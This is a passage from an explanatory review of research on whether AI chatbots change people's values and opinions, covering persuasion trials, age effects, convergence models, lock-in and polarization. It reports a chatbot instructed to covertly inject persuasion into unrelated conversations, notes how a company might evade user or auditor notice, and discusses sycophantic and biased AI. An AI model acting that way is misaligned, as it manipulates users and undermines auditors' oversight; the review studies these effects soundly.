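Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Chatbots persuade very well once a persuasive conversation starts, but such conversations are rare when people choose their own subjects. Only 0.04% of conversations on the app were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which users or outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

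Their other results suggest that survey experiments may overstate the effect of AI persuasion in a second way. Before the trial, the team tested open conversations about basic income on people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. Conversations with the two models used in the app shifted their views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, while the open conversation in the main trial shifted registered voters' views by 0.36. The two tests differed in other respects, but people who regularly take part in online studies may be unusually willing to engage with an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited their 2026 participants through Prolific.

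The comparison between 0.034 and 0.36 also makes covert persuasion look weaker than it is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group may have heard the argument days or weeks before the survey. Some people in the covert group had a conversation within 24 hours of the survey that gave the AI an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people were not randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive, but fading could account for a good part of the gap.

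The covert chatbot also said little about basic income, raising it at most once in a conversation and typically using 54 words, compared with the open chatbot's 212. The researchers changed only its instructions and did not train the model to persuade. If people asked a chatbot whether basic income would work, it could say much more without arousing suspicion, although an ordinary chatbot would probably give them both sides.

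The choice of issue could make the result overstate or understate the effect on other subjects. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, so their views on it should be easier to change than their views on abortion. But a chatbot can also influence people when they aren't discussing policy. If a model consistently favours personal growth over staying close to family, as three models did in the study of Reddit dilemmas, that preference can shape its answer whenever someone asks for advice about a job or a relationship. Velez and colleagues point out that such a general lean would give auditors more chances to detect it, but would also give the chatbot far more chances to influence people.

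What an eight-week effect implies for a lifetime depends almost entirely on whether effects accumulate. If every eight weeks added a lasting 0.034 standard deviations, opinion would shift by about 0.22 standard deviations in a year, more than American support for same-sex marriage rose over four years in the panels that Ekstam studied. If each new effect only replaced the previous one as it faded, the shift would still be 0.034 after forty years. The weekly surveys don't support growth as fast as 0.22 a year, but they are too imprecise to rule out slower growth.

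The trial is good evidence that a company can't quietly turn adult opinion on a chosen policy within two months by inserting occasional remarks into conversations about other topics. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on people who ask a chatbot for moral or political advice for years.

### Evidence on settled values

None of these trials has shown a lasting change in a settled value, and hardly any looked for one. The long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest in duration, but it measured opinions on ten British policy questions rather than values. Teng and colleagues came closer to measuring values, but they studied young people for two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measured how people rank their priorities and found only a temporary shift.

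The 1.9 points that remained after about ten months are still notable for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If opinions on these questions have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, as is common on such scales, 1.9 points is about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Edelmann and colleagues calculated that people change by about that much on a typical attitude in ten years, so one conversation may have shifted adults as much as a normal decade does, at least for several months. However, everyday life pushes people in many directions that partly cancel out, whereas each of these conversations pushed them towards a set position.

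The average also doesn't show how many people changed. Every participant may have moved by about 2 points, or one in twenty may have moved by 38 points while the rest returned to where they started. The second pattern would be closer to adult reopening, because those few people would have changed their minds rather than just softened their answers.

A direct test would follow people over 40 who discuss real decisions with a chatbot for a year or more. It would need to measure how they rank security, achievement and care for others, both before they start and at least twice after they stop. It would also need a comparison group, since values drift with age even without AI.

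## Testing whether AI moves the young more than the old

Most people in the chatbot trials were past early adulthood, and many of them changed their answers. Younger people might have changed theirs more. A trial is a good way to test this because all participants have much the same conversation, so a gap between age groups can't come from unequal exposure.

If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, the effect of a conversation should fall steeply after the twenties. Under increasing persistence, it should decline slowly throughout life, and under the life stages hypothesis, it should rise again in old age. Visser and Krosnick add the possibility that age makes no difference, which they call perpetual susceptibility. If that were true, adults' views would be stable mainly because so little challenges them.

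### The same challenge at every age

Visser and Krosnick tested these predictions with telephone surveys. In a 1996 survey, 1,511 American adults heard about an imaginary war and said whether the United States should send troops. The interviewer then asked whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite.

| Age | 18–25 | 26–35 | 36–50 | 51–65 | 66–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
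| Would change their minds | 57% | 49% | 44% | 45% | 43% |

These figures, adjusted for education, sex and race, look like the impressionable years pattern. But Visser and Krosnick favoured the life stages hypothesis, because a curve fitted to people's exact ages turned upwards after about 60. They argue that the oldest band hides this rise, since it contains many more people near 66 than near 90. However, the curve was a parabola, which cannot fall and then stay flat. If openness drops steeply in youth and then levels off, a fitted parabola will still tend to turn upwards at the end. A more flexible curve fitted no better, but the late rise is still much less certain than the early fall.

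The early fall was moderate, with people aged 18 to 25 about a quarter more likely than older people to say they would change their minds. This gives a rough idea of the age difference to look for in AI trials.

### The Kobe experiment

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared how younger and older people responded to AI-written arguments. At Kobe University in Japan, the researchers tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 on two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

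Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. About a third switched sides of the scale.

| Reversed their judgment | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 13 of 56 (23%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
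| Footbridge dilemma | 18 of 56 (32%) | 30 of 74 (41%) |

The older group reversed more often in both dilemmas, the opposite of what the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. But the groups were small. Given the margin of error, the 16-point gap in the switch dilemma could be anywhere from about zero to 32 points, and the combined test of both dilemmas was not statistically significant (*p* = .08). The older group's ratings did move significantly further in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

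In the footbridge dilemma, cognitive functioning mattered more than age. Older people who reversed their judgments had scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test. Across both age groups, people with an IQ ten points lower had nearly double the odds of reversing. This fits one explanation for the life stages hypothesis, which is that some old people become less able to argue back.

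The experiment had no comparison group that simply answered twice. Someone who wavers between 3 and 4 on the scale will sometimes appear to reverse their judgment without being persuaded. This may have happened more often in the older group, since Krosnick and Alwin found more random error in the survey answers of people over 65.

The two groups also differed in their experience with AI. 84% of the students had used a system like ChatGPT before, compared with 12% of the older people, who may have been responding partly to the novelty. Previous use did not predict who reversed, but so few of the older people had used such a system that the analysis could easily have missed a connection. If novelty explains the older group's response, the students may not respond the same way when they are 74.

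The arguments may also have suited the older group better. Most participants initially approved of pulling the switch, so most read an argument against sacrificing anyone. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that older people are already more inclined to oppose such a sacrifice.

Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study by publishing their planned analysis in advance. They also did not follow participants up, so nobody knows whether the reversals lasted until the next day. The study included nobody between 29 and 64, so it can't show whether people like Martin, the fictional 55-year-old, are harder to move than both the younger and older participants, as the life stages hypothesis predicts. The study gives a reason to doubt that old people are immune to AI arguments, but it provides little evidence about settled values.

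### Age in the large trials

The large persuasion trials have far more participants, but they focus on comparisons other than age. Chen and colleagues compared models, issues, instructions and directions of argument. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, and the results held after adjusting for age. That adjustment accounts for chance age differences between people who had the persuasive conversation and those who did not, but it still produces one average effect for everyone, which could hide a large effect on the young and a small one on the old.

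Other trials did plan to compare subgroups. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy with chatbots that were not told to persuade them. Nearly half were 45 or older, but the paper highlights subgroup results for political party and initial opinion. Velez and colleagues examined 17 subgroups in their eight-week trial. The covert chatbot had larger effects on the app's heaviest users and on people with moderate prior use of AI, but most subgroup differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

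The headline results of these trials therefore neither support nor contradict a fall with age. Splitting the data into young and old would help, but a simple split could mislead. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation about basic income moved people who had supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22. Suppose that 70% of young participants and 40% of old ones were supporters, and that everyone else was an opponent. The average effects would then be:

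young: 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.36

old: 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.30

A fair test of whether AI persuades the young more than the old has to compare young and old people who started with the same opinion. Otherwise, the young could appear easier to persuade even if age itself made no difference.

### How large an age difference a trial can detect

Comparing age groups also takes many more people than measuring an average effect. The standard error of an estimate describes how much it would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. If the effect in the whole sample has a standard error of *s*, the effect in each half of the sample has a standard error of √2 × *s*. The difference between the halves combines the uncertainty of both:

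standard error of the difference = √(2*s*² + 2*s*²) = 2*s*

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the standard error was .027 for the open conversation and .018 for the covert treatment. Splitting the sample into equal halves would therefore reveal age differences of at least:

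open conversation: 2.8 × 2 × .027 ≈ .15 standard deviations

covert treatment: 2.8 × 2 × .018 ≈ .10 standard deviations

The open conversation had an average effect of 0.36, so a gap of 0.15 would mean an effect of about 0.43 in one half of the sample and 0.28 in the other, which is a large difference but a possible one. For the covert treatment, a gap of 0.10 would be about three times the average effect of 0.034. One half would have to move by about 0.08 and the other slightly in the wrong direction. Finding no age difference in the covert effect would therefore be almost no evidence that age doesn't matter.

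Equal halves also suit the impressionable years hypothesis badly. The participants averaged 48 years old, so the younger half would include many people in their thirties and forties, whose attitudes should already be settled. If people under 30 moved by .20 more than everyone else, the gap between the two halves would be only about .07. Comparing the under-30s directly with everyone older avoids this problem, but they made up only 17% of the sample. When a share *p* of the sample is in the younger group, the standard error of the difference is:

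*s* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

| Younger group's share of the sample | Detectable gap, open conversation | Detectable gap, covert treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .15 SD | .10 SD |
| 17% | .20 SD | .13 SD |
| 6% | .32 SD | .21 SD |

The last row is realistic for some trials. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 6% of the 2,012 participants were aged 18 to 24, and about as few were 65 or older. A sample like this provides the least evidence about the ages where the rival hypotheses disagree most.

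If young people were a quarter easier to persuade than everyone else, as in Visser and Krosnick's survey, the open conversation would move them by about .09 standard deviations more. Detecting that gap with 17% of participants under 30 would take about 7,600 people, and Velez and colleagues had 1,406. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had about ten times the 7,600 needed, and the team has published its replication materials. A careful analysis by age might therefore settle much of the question about immediate effects without new conversations.

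### Moving people and keeping them moved

The age group that moves most during a conversation may not change most in the long run. After George Floyd's death, older people turned against the police less than younger people did, and for a shorter time. If AI conversations work the same way, a survey taken immediately afterwards would understate the lasting difference between young and old.

But the learning model of Bartels and Jackman implies that older people keep a larger share of any change. In the example used to explain that model, one new consideration moved someone who had met 4 before from 5 to 5.8, and someone who had met 39 from 5 to 5.1. Suppose each then meets ten more considerations that point back to 5. The first person falls to about 5.27 and the second to 5.08. The first has kept a third of the shift and the second 80%, because each new consideration moves a more experienced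 person less, including those that would undo the change. The first person is still further from 5, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 0.7 points to about 0.2.

Only follow-ups that compare age groups can show which pattern applies to chatbots, and they need even larger samples because less of the effect remains by then. In the trial that set AI against champion debaters, about 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months, with a standard error of roughly 0.7. If those participants were split into equal halves by age, the trial could reliably detect a gap between the halves only if it were at least about 4 points, more than twice the whole remaining effect.

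An age comparison based only on attitudes might miss a difference in behaviour, because the approaches that changed attitudes most in the petition trials were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Dinas found that voting strengthens people's existing preferences only when they are young. If signing a petition works the same way, a chatbot that persuades people to sign could have a more lasting effect on a 20-year-old than on a 55-year-old, even if it changed their opinions equally at first. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by surveying both age groups again a year later.

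### The missing teenagers

The impressionable years begin in late adolescence, but persuasion trials seldom include anyone under 18. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults, and Velez and colleagues recruited only registered voters. Parents normally must consent to a child taking part in research, and an experiment designed to change a child's political views would be hard to justify. The trials therefore leave out an age group that already uses chatbots heavily, at least in Britain.

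Old laboratory studies suggest that testing only adults could hide much of the age pattern. Visser and Krosnick cite one from 1907–8 in which children aged 7 to 14 were three times as susceptible to attitude change as teenagers aged 16 to 19. In another, from 1958, 8-year-olds changed almost three times as much as 14-year-olds. A third, from 1933, found more change among students finishing high school than among those finishing college, and less still among older adults. None of these studies used representative samples, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But if susceptibility falls mostly before 18, a trial of adults could find the same effect at every age, and researchers could wrongly conclude that youth makes no difference.

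Researchers could study teenagers without trying to change their politics. They could regularly survey them about their values and their ordinary use of chatbots, or randomly vary whether a school's AI tutor gives its own view on a moral question in a novel or only asks for the student's. Researchers have limited time to measure values that AI hasn't yet influenced. Someone who turned 18 in late 2026 was 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so the youngest adults in a new trial may already hold views that earlier conversations with AI helped to form.

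## Testing whether AI makes people's values more alike

Claims that AI makes people's values more alike often mix up three changes: a shift in the average, a smaller spread between individuals, and a smaller gap between cohorts. If AI moved everyone's values by the same amount in the same direction, the average would shift but people would be no more alike than before.

Spread and the cohort gap are linked through the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. For two cohorts of equal size and equal spread:

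total variance = variance within each cohort + (gap / 2)²

Suppose young people rate security at 4 on average and older people at 7, with a standard deviation of 2 within each cohort. If the cohorts are the same size, the total variance is 4 + 1.5² = 6.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 for the whole population. If the gap between cohorts closed completely, the population's standard deviation would fall only to 2. If the gap stayed the same but the standard deviation within each cohort halved, it would fall to 1.8. Generational differences could therefore vanish while most of the variation remained.

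### A simple model of convergence

Suppose that AI favours a common point, *c*, and that each year everyone moves a small fraction, *k*, of the way towards it from their own position, *x*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *k*(*c* − *x*(*t*))

The distance between any two people then shrinks by the fraction *k* each year, so after *t* years:

spread(*t*) = (1 − *k*)ᵗ × spread(0)

With *k* = .01, 82% of the original spread remains after 20 years and 67% after 40. The yearly changes would be tiny. If *c* were 5, someone at 8 would move only 0.03 points in the first year. If the population's average were already 5, it would stay there, so surveys that reported only averages wouldn't show the convergence.

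The gap between cohorts could grow even while people within each cohort became more alike. Suppose the common point, *c*, is 3, the young average is 5 and the old average is 7. If the young move 2% of the remaining distance to *c* each year and the old move 0.5%, the averages after 20 years will be 4.3 and 6.6, and the gap will have widened from 2 points to 2.3. The young average may well lie between the common point and the old average, as it does here, because Zhang and colleagues found that models were closest to people who prize stimulation and self-direction, which young people already value more than older people do.

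The model also leaves out whatever keeps people's opinions different. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarises the classical alternatives. In the DeGroot model, people average their neighbours' opinions until everyone agrees. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they stay attached to their initial opinion. In bounded-confidence models, they ignore opinions too far from their own, which can leave several clusters of opinion.

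Attachment matters most here, because many attitudes in the panel surveys seemed to return to a personal baseline. Suppose people also move 9% of the way back to their own baseline each year. The spread would then settle at:

.09 / (.09 + .01) = 90% of its original size

It would fall no further however long people kept using AI, and it would recover if they stopped.

### When AI leans towards the user

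An AI system doesn't have to pull everyone to the same point. Let *m* be how closely it matches the user's own view:

target = *c* + *m*(*x* − *c*)

spread(*t*) = (1 − *k*(1 − *m*))ᵗ × spread(0)

| What the AI does | *m* | Spread after 20 years | Spread after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the same position with everyone | 0 | 82% | 67% |
| Goes halfway to the user's view | 0.5 | 90% | 82% |
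| Repeats the user's view | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Exaggerates the user's view by half | 1.5 | 110% | 122% |

The AI's persuasiveness, *k*, determines only the speed of the change, while the direction depends on *m*. The Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory found only a slight lean towards each user's party, which suggests that *m* was low for those questions. But *m* should describe what people take from a conversation as well as what the chatbot writes. If someone remembers only the half of a balanced answer that they already agreed with, the effect is the same as if the chatbot had agreed with them.

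### An experiment on value priorities

The most direct evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, in which Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether talking to AI changes how people rank their values. They divided 200 American adults into four groups of 50. Everyone read three real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner is happy. After each one, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and completed a third of a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

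Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, three of the groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything, and did not mention any values in the instructions. The fourth group read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models.

The main outcome was personal focus, which is the weight people give to openness and self-enhancement minus the weight they give to conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with reading the text, the conversations raised it by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Participants' ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, hardly changed, though it fell relative to other values.

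All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, but the shift didn't last. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the three groups were within 0.1 points of the comparison group. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift may have come from spending more time on the dilemma.

The researchers tested for convergence by measuring how far each person's value profile was from the average profile of the others in their group. They then separated the order in which people rank their values from how far apart they rate them. For example, two people may both put achievement first and tradition last, but one may rate them three points apart and the other only half a point. In the table, a negative number means that people who talked to an AI became more alike relative to the comparison group.

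| Change in spread | Right after the conversation | After the next dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Whole profiles | −0.13 (*p* = .27) | −0.35 (*p* < .001) |
| Which values people favour | +0.14 (*p* = .04) | −0.04 (*p* = .60) |
| How strongly they distinguish between values | −0.08 (*p* = .45) | −0.26 (*p* = .004) |

People did not detectably converge on which values they favoured, and right after the conversation they were slightly more varied. Later, the spread of their whole value profiles fell relative to the comparison group, by about 27% of the starting level, because of reduced relative variation in how strongly people distinguished between values. This is a kind of convergence, but the conversations may not have caused it. It appeared only after the shift in average values had faded, and about half of it came from the comparison group growing more varied.

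The advice didn't converge either. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but these conversations had gone in different directions.

### Why 50 people per group can miss convergence

With a group of 50 people, researchers can detect a shift in the average because everyone who moves the same way adds to the evidence. A change in spread is harder to detect because spread depends heavily on the few people furthest from the middle, and chance largely decides how many of them end up in a small group.

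If values follow a bell curve, researchers comparing two groups of *n* people have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in spread if it is at least:

2.8 / √*n* (on a logarithmic scale)

With 50 people per group, the smallest difference in spread that a study can reliably detect is about 0.4 on a log scale, which means that one group has to be about a third less varied than the other. Measuring the same people several times can improve precision. The researchers calculated that, for them to detect a change, an AI group's spread had to shift by about 0.33 points relative to the comparison group, or about a quarter of the starting spread.

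The convergence model implies much smaller changes. At *k* = .01, a study would need about 78,000 people per group to detect the 1% fall after the first year, and about 200 per group to detect the 18% fall after 20 years.

The average can also shift a lot while people's values converge only a little. If the models moved everyone a tenth of the way towards a point four standard deviations from the original average, the average would shift by 0.4 standard deviations, but the spread would shrink by only 10%. The experiment could easily have missed a reduction that small.

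### Policy views and everyday choices

Larger experiments have measured convergence in policy views and in choices, with different results. Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced briefings, discuss policies in small groups and question experts. The polls reduced the standard deviation of people's views by 0.13 on a 0–10 scale and brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together.

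After people discussed the same policies with a chatbot, the standard deviation of their views rose by about 0.1, and the gap between the parties did not detectably change. The rise could be due to chance, since it was not clearly larger than in a control group that talked about travel (*p* = .07). The six models, each from a different company, affected people's views in much the same way, but this didn't make those views more similar.

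Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have prevented convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested sycophancy's effects directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then made their choice, in some cases after a three-minute chat with an AI.

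The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the chat narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without AI. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the gap no longer narrowed, but it did not widen either. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected ordinary AI advice to increase the gap.

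The model's *m* seems to have stayed below 1 even with a flattering chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the flattery and still learn something from the answer. Moral decisions converged about as much as others, but a decision can change without a change in values. Someone may send $1 instead of $2 after thinking harder about the 10% chance that the money will be lost, and still value generosity as much as before.

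The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the average views of two opposing groups can move closer together while views within each group become more varied. Neither experiment was designed to test whether young and old people's views moved closer together, which would weaken cohort replacement.

### Evidence about writing and ideas

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues more broadly that language models make people's writing and thinking more alike. The models learn to predict likely words, so they favour common phrases and viewpoints over rare ones. Millions of people use the same few models to write and think, and what they produce becomes part of what others read.

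The review covers language, perspectives and reasoning. It cites direct evidence that human writing is changing, including a decline in stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific papers. On perspectives, it relies mostly on studies of the opinions that models express. These studies don't show that users have adopted those opinions.

Later studies confirm that AI writing is less varied than human writing. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the topics of 195 New York Times debates. About 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. The models were also less likely to take a strong stance. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that AI-generated ideas were more alike than human ones.

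However, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of this research compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, whereas many people edit or argue with what a model suggests. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment with AI-assisted writers, whose stories earned higher ratings for creativity but resembled one another more.

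None of these results shows that the writers' values became more alike. Forty students can hand in nearly identical essays on euthanasia and still disagree about it. Similar essays could still affect people's values indirectly if people read the same few arguments everywhere and never come across the unusual ones that might have changed their minds.

### From words to attitudes

Writing with AI could affect values more directly if people come to believe what they write. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used an assistant that suggested text for one side. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.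 They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this in 2026 with two experiments on biased AI autocomplete suggestions, in which 2,582 people in total wrote about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, people who wrote without AI did not shift from the opinions they had given weeks earlier. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not protect them from its influence.

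Scientific American reports that attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text, so copying the words can't be the whole explanation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that a suggestion can draw a writer's attention to one framing of the issue before they have decided what to say. If they then rewrite the suggestion using their own tone and experiences, it may come to feel like their own idea. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, so this remains a hypothesis.

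These experiments show that an assistant can shift people towards its position, at least for the length of a survey, but they don't show that views converge across a population. Jakesch and colleagues gave some people an assistant that favoured social media and others one that opposed it, which pushed the two groups apart. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population. That would shift the average, but the spread of views would shrink only if the people furthest from the model's position moved the most.

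### The lock-in hypothesis

The convergence model and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) both treat the AI's position as fixed. But companies keep training models on what people write and prefer, and some of those people have already been talking to earlier models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

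The problem is double counting. A user tells the AI her opinion, and the AI learns from it along with everyone else's. When the AI later repeats the combined opinion to her, she treats it as independent confirmation, although part of it came from her. Her confidence rises, the AI learns from her stronger opinion, and the cycle repeats.

Qiu and colleagues write this down for a group of *N*, made up of one AI and *N* − 1 users. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users also keep collecting evidence about the world. The group never settles on the truth if:

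(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in requires both weights to be only slightly above 0.1. But the weight the AI gives each person probably falls as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so even a billion users may not make lock-in certain. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of one person, then (*N* − 1) × λ₁ = 1, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Many people may trust it that much about tax law, but probably far fewer would about abortion.

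Convergence doesn't depend on this feedback. If the AI's position moved each year to its users' current average, spread in the simple model would still fall to 82% after 20 years. The average would stay where it was instead of drifting towards a fixed point.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about a political or social question. The authority based its view on theirs. On all four questions tested, the simulated people ended up close together at an extreme position. But they received no outside evidence, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

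For real-world evidence, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards when each of three new model versions arrived. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

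These measures track what people wrote about, not what they believed. Two users with opposite views on abortion could count as similar because both mentioned it. People might also use a new version for different purposes, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

An experiment with people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, supports one step in the loop. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. But people may defer more readily about unclear impressions of faces than about their own values, so the experiment can't show that moral views would lock in.

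### The case for fragmentation

AI could also push groups further apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side, although the comments also became less hostile.

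The polarization occurred mostly among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance. Comments that AI had probably helped to write tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced agreement between allies more than it softened disagreements between opponents.

Wang and colleagues measured ideology by comparing users' words with speeches in Congress, so the users may have changed how they wrote without changing what they thought. They also couldn't tell whether AI helped write any particular comment. Still, the result helps explain how AI can homogenize writing in one setting and polarize it in another. AI may give much the same arguments to everyone who asks for an essay, but write replies that agree with whatever post the user is answering.

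Commercial pressure could make chatbots more agreeable. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no rise in sycophancy since 2024 across 102 other models.

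Personalization could have a stronger effect than flattery. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which AI influenced a group's opinions most when it adapted to each user's profile. Language models simulated the users here too, so this is weak evidence about real people.

Whether competition between AI companies preserves variety in people's values depends on who uses which model. Suppose people's values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and two models pull their users towards 3 and 7, with *k* = .01. If people pick a model at random, the standard deviation falls to 85% of its starting value after 20 years, because users of each model become more alike faster than the two groups separate. If everyone below 5 picks the first model and everyone above 5 picks the second, the standard deviation ends at about 102% of its starting value, but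 people form two clusters.

Such a division is unlikely for now, given the similarity between models that Zhang and colleagues found. It would become more likely if companies built chatbots with distinct moral or political outlooks and people chose the ones they already agreed with.

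## Detecting an effect in a whole population

A country's values are always changing for reasons unrelated to AI. To show that AI has altered the normal pattern, researchers need to decide in advance what that change would look like in survey data, then rule out other causes that could produce the same figures.

### The sign of each effect

If AI is shaping young people's values, people who are 20 in 2030 should differ from people who were 20 in 2015 by more than the usual change between cohorts, and the difference should persist when they are 35. A gap between today's young and old is not evidence of an AI effect by itself, because there has nearly always been one.

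Convergence appears as a smaller standard deviation within cohorts or a narrower gap between their averages. But survey answers contain random error, which adds to their spread:

measured variance = true variance + error variance

If the true variance is 4 and the error variance is 3, the measured standard deviation is √7, or 2.65. A clearer questionnaire that cut the error variance to 2 would lower the measured standard deviation to √6, or 2.45. People would appear 7% more alike even though nobody's values had changed.

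If AI persuasion reopened adults' values to change, the positions of people over about 35 should become less stable. Corrected for measurement error, those positions normally correlate at .90 or more over two years. People who moved should also still hold their new positions in later surveys. But the correlation wouldn't fall if all adults shifted by the same amount, so the only sign of such a shift would be a lasting change in the older cohorts' averages.

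| | Newest cohort | Spread | People over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shapes the young | Breaks from the trend of earlier cohorts and stays different | Little change within cohorts | As stable as before |
| AI makes people more alike | May resemble older cohorts more | Falls within or between cohorts | Can be as stable as before |
| AI reopens adults | No particular sign | Could rise or fall | Lower stability or a shared shift, with lasting changes |

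An overall average doesn't show whether opinion shifted because individuals changed their minds or because younger cohorts replaced older ones. American opinion became much more favourable to both same-sex marriage and legal marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about same-sex marriage. They found only weak signs of this for marijuana and concluded that cohort replacement had mostly driven that shift.

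### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

Suppose that 55-year-olds in 2036 care more about security than 55-year-olds did in 2026. The two groups are the same age, but they were born ten years apart and answered in different decades, so either difference could be the reason. Following people born in 1981 from 2026 to 2036 keeps the cohort the same, but they also grow ten years older. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* traces the problem to simple algebra, in which any two of the quantities fix the third:

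age = year − birth year

Suppose each has a steady effect on a survey score:

score = *A* × age + *P* × year + *C* × birth year

Following one cohort over time gives *A* + *P*. Comparing people of the same age in different years gives *P* + *C*, and comparing younger with older people in the same year gives *C* − *A*. None of these gives *A*, *P* or *C* alone. If *A* + *P* and *C* − *A* are both 0.2 points a year, ageing may have no effect, with *P* and *C* both at 0.2. Or ageing may add 0.2 points a year, with *P* at 0 and *C* at 0.4. A larger survey would not help, because infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well (Fosse and Winship, 2016, *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Models*).

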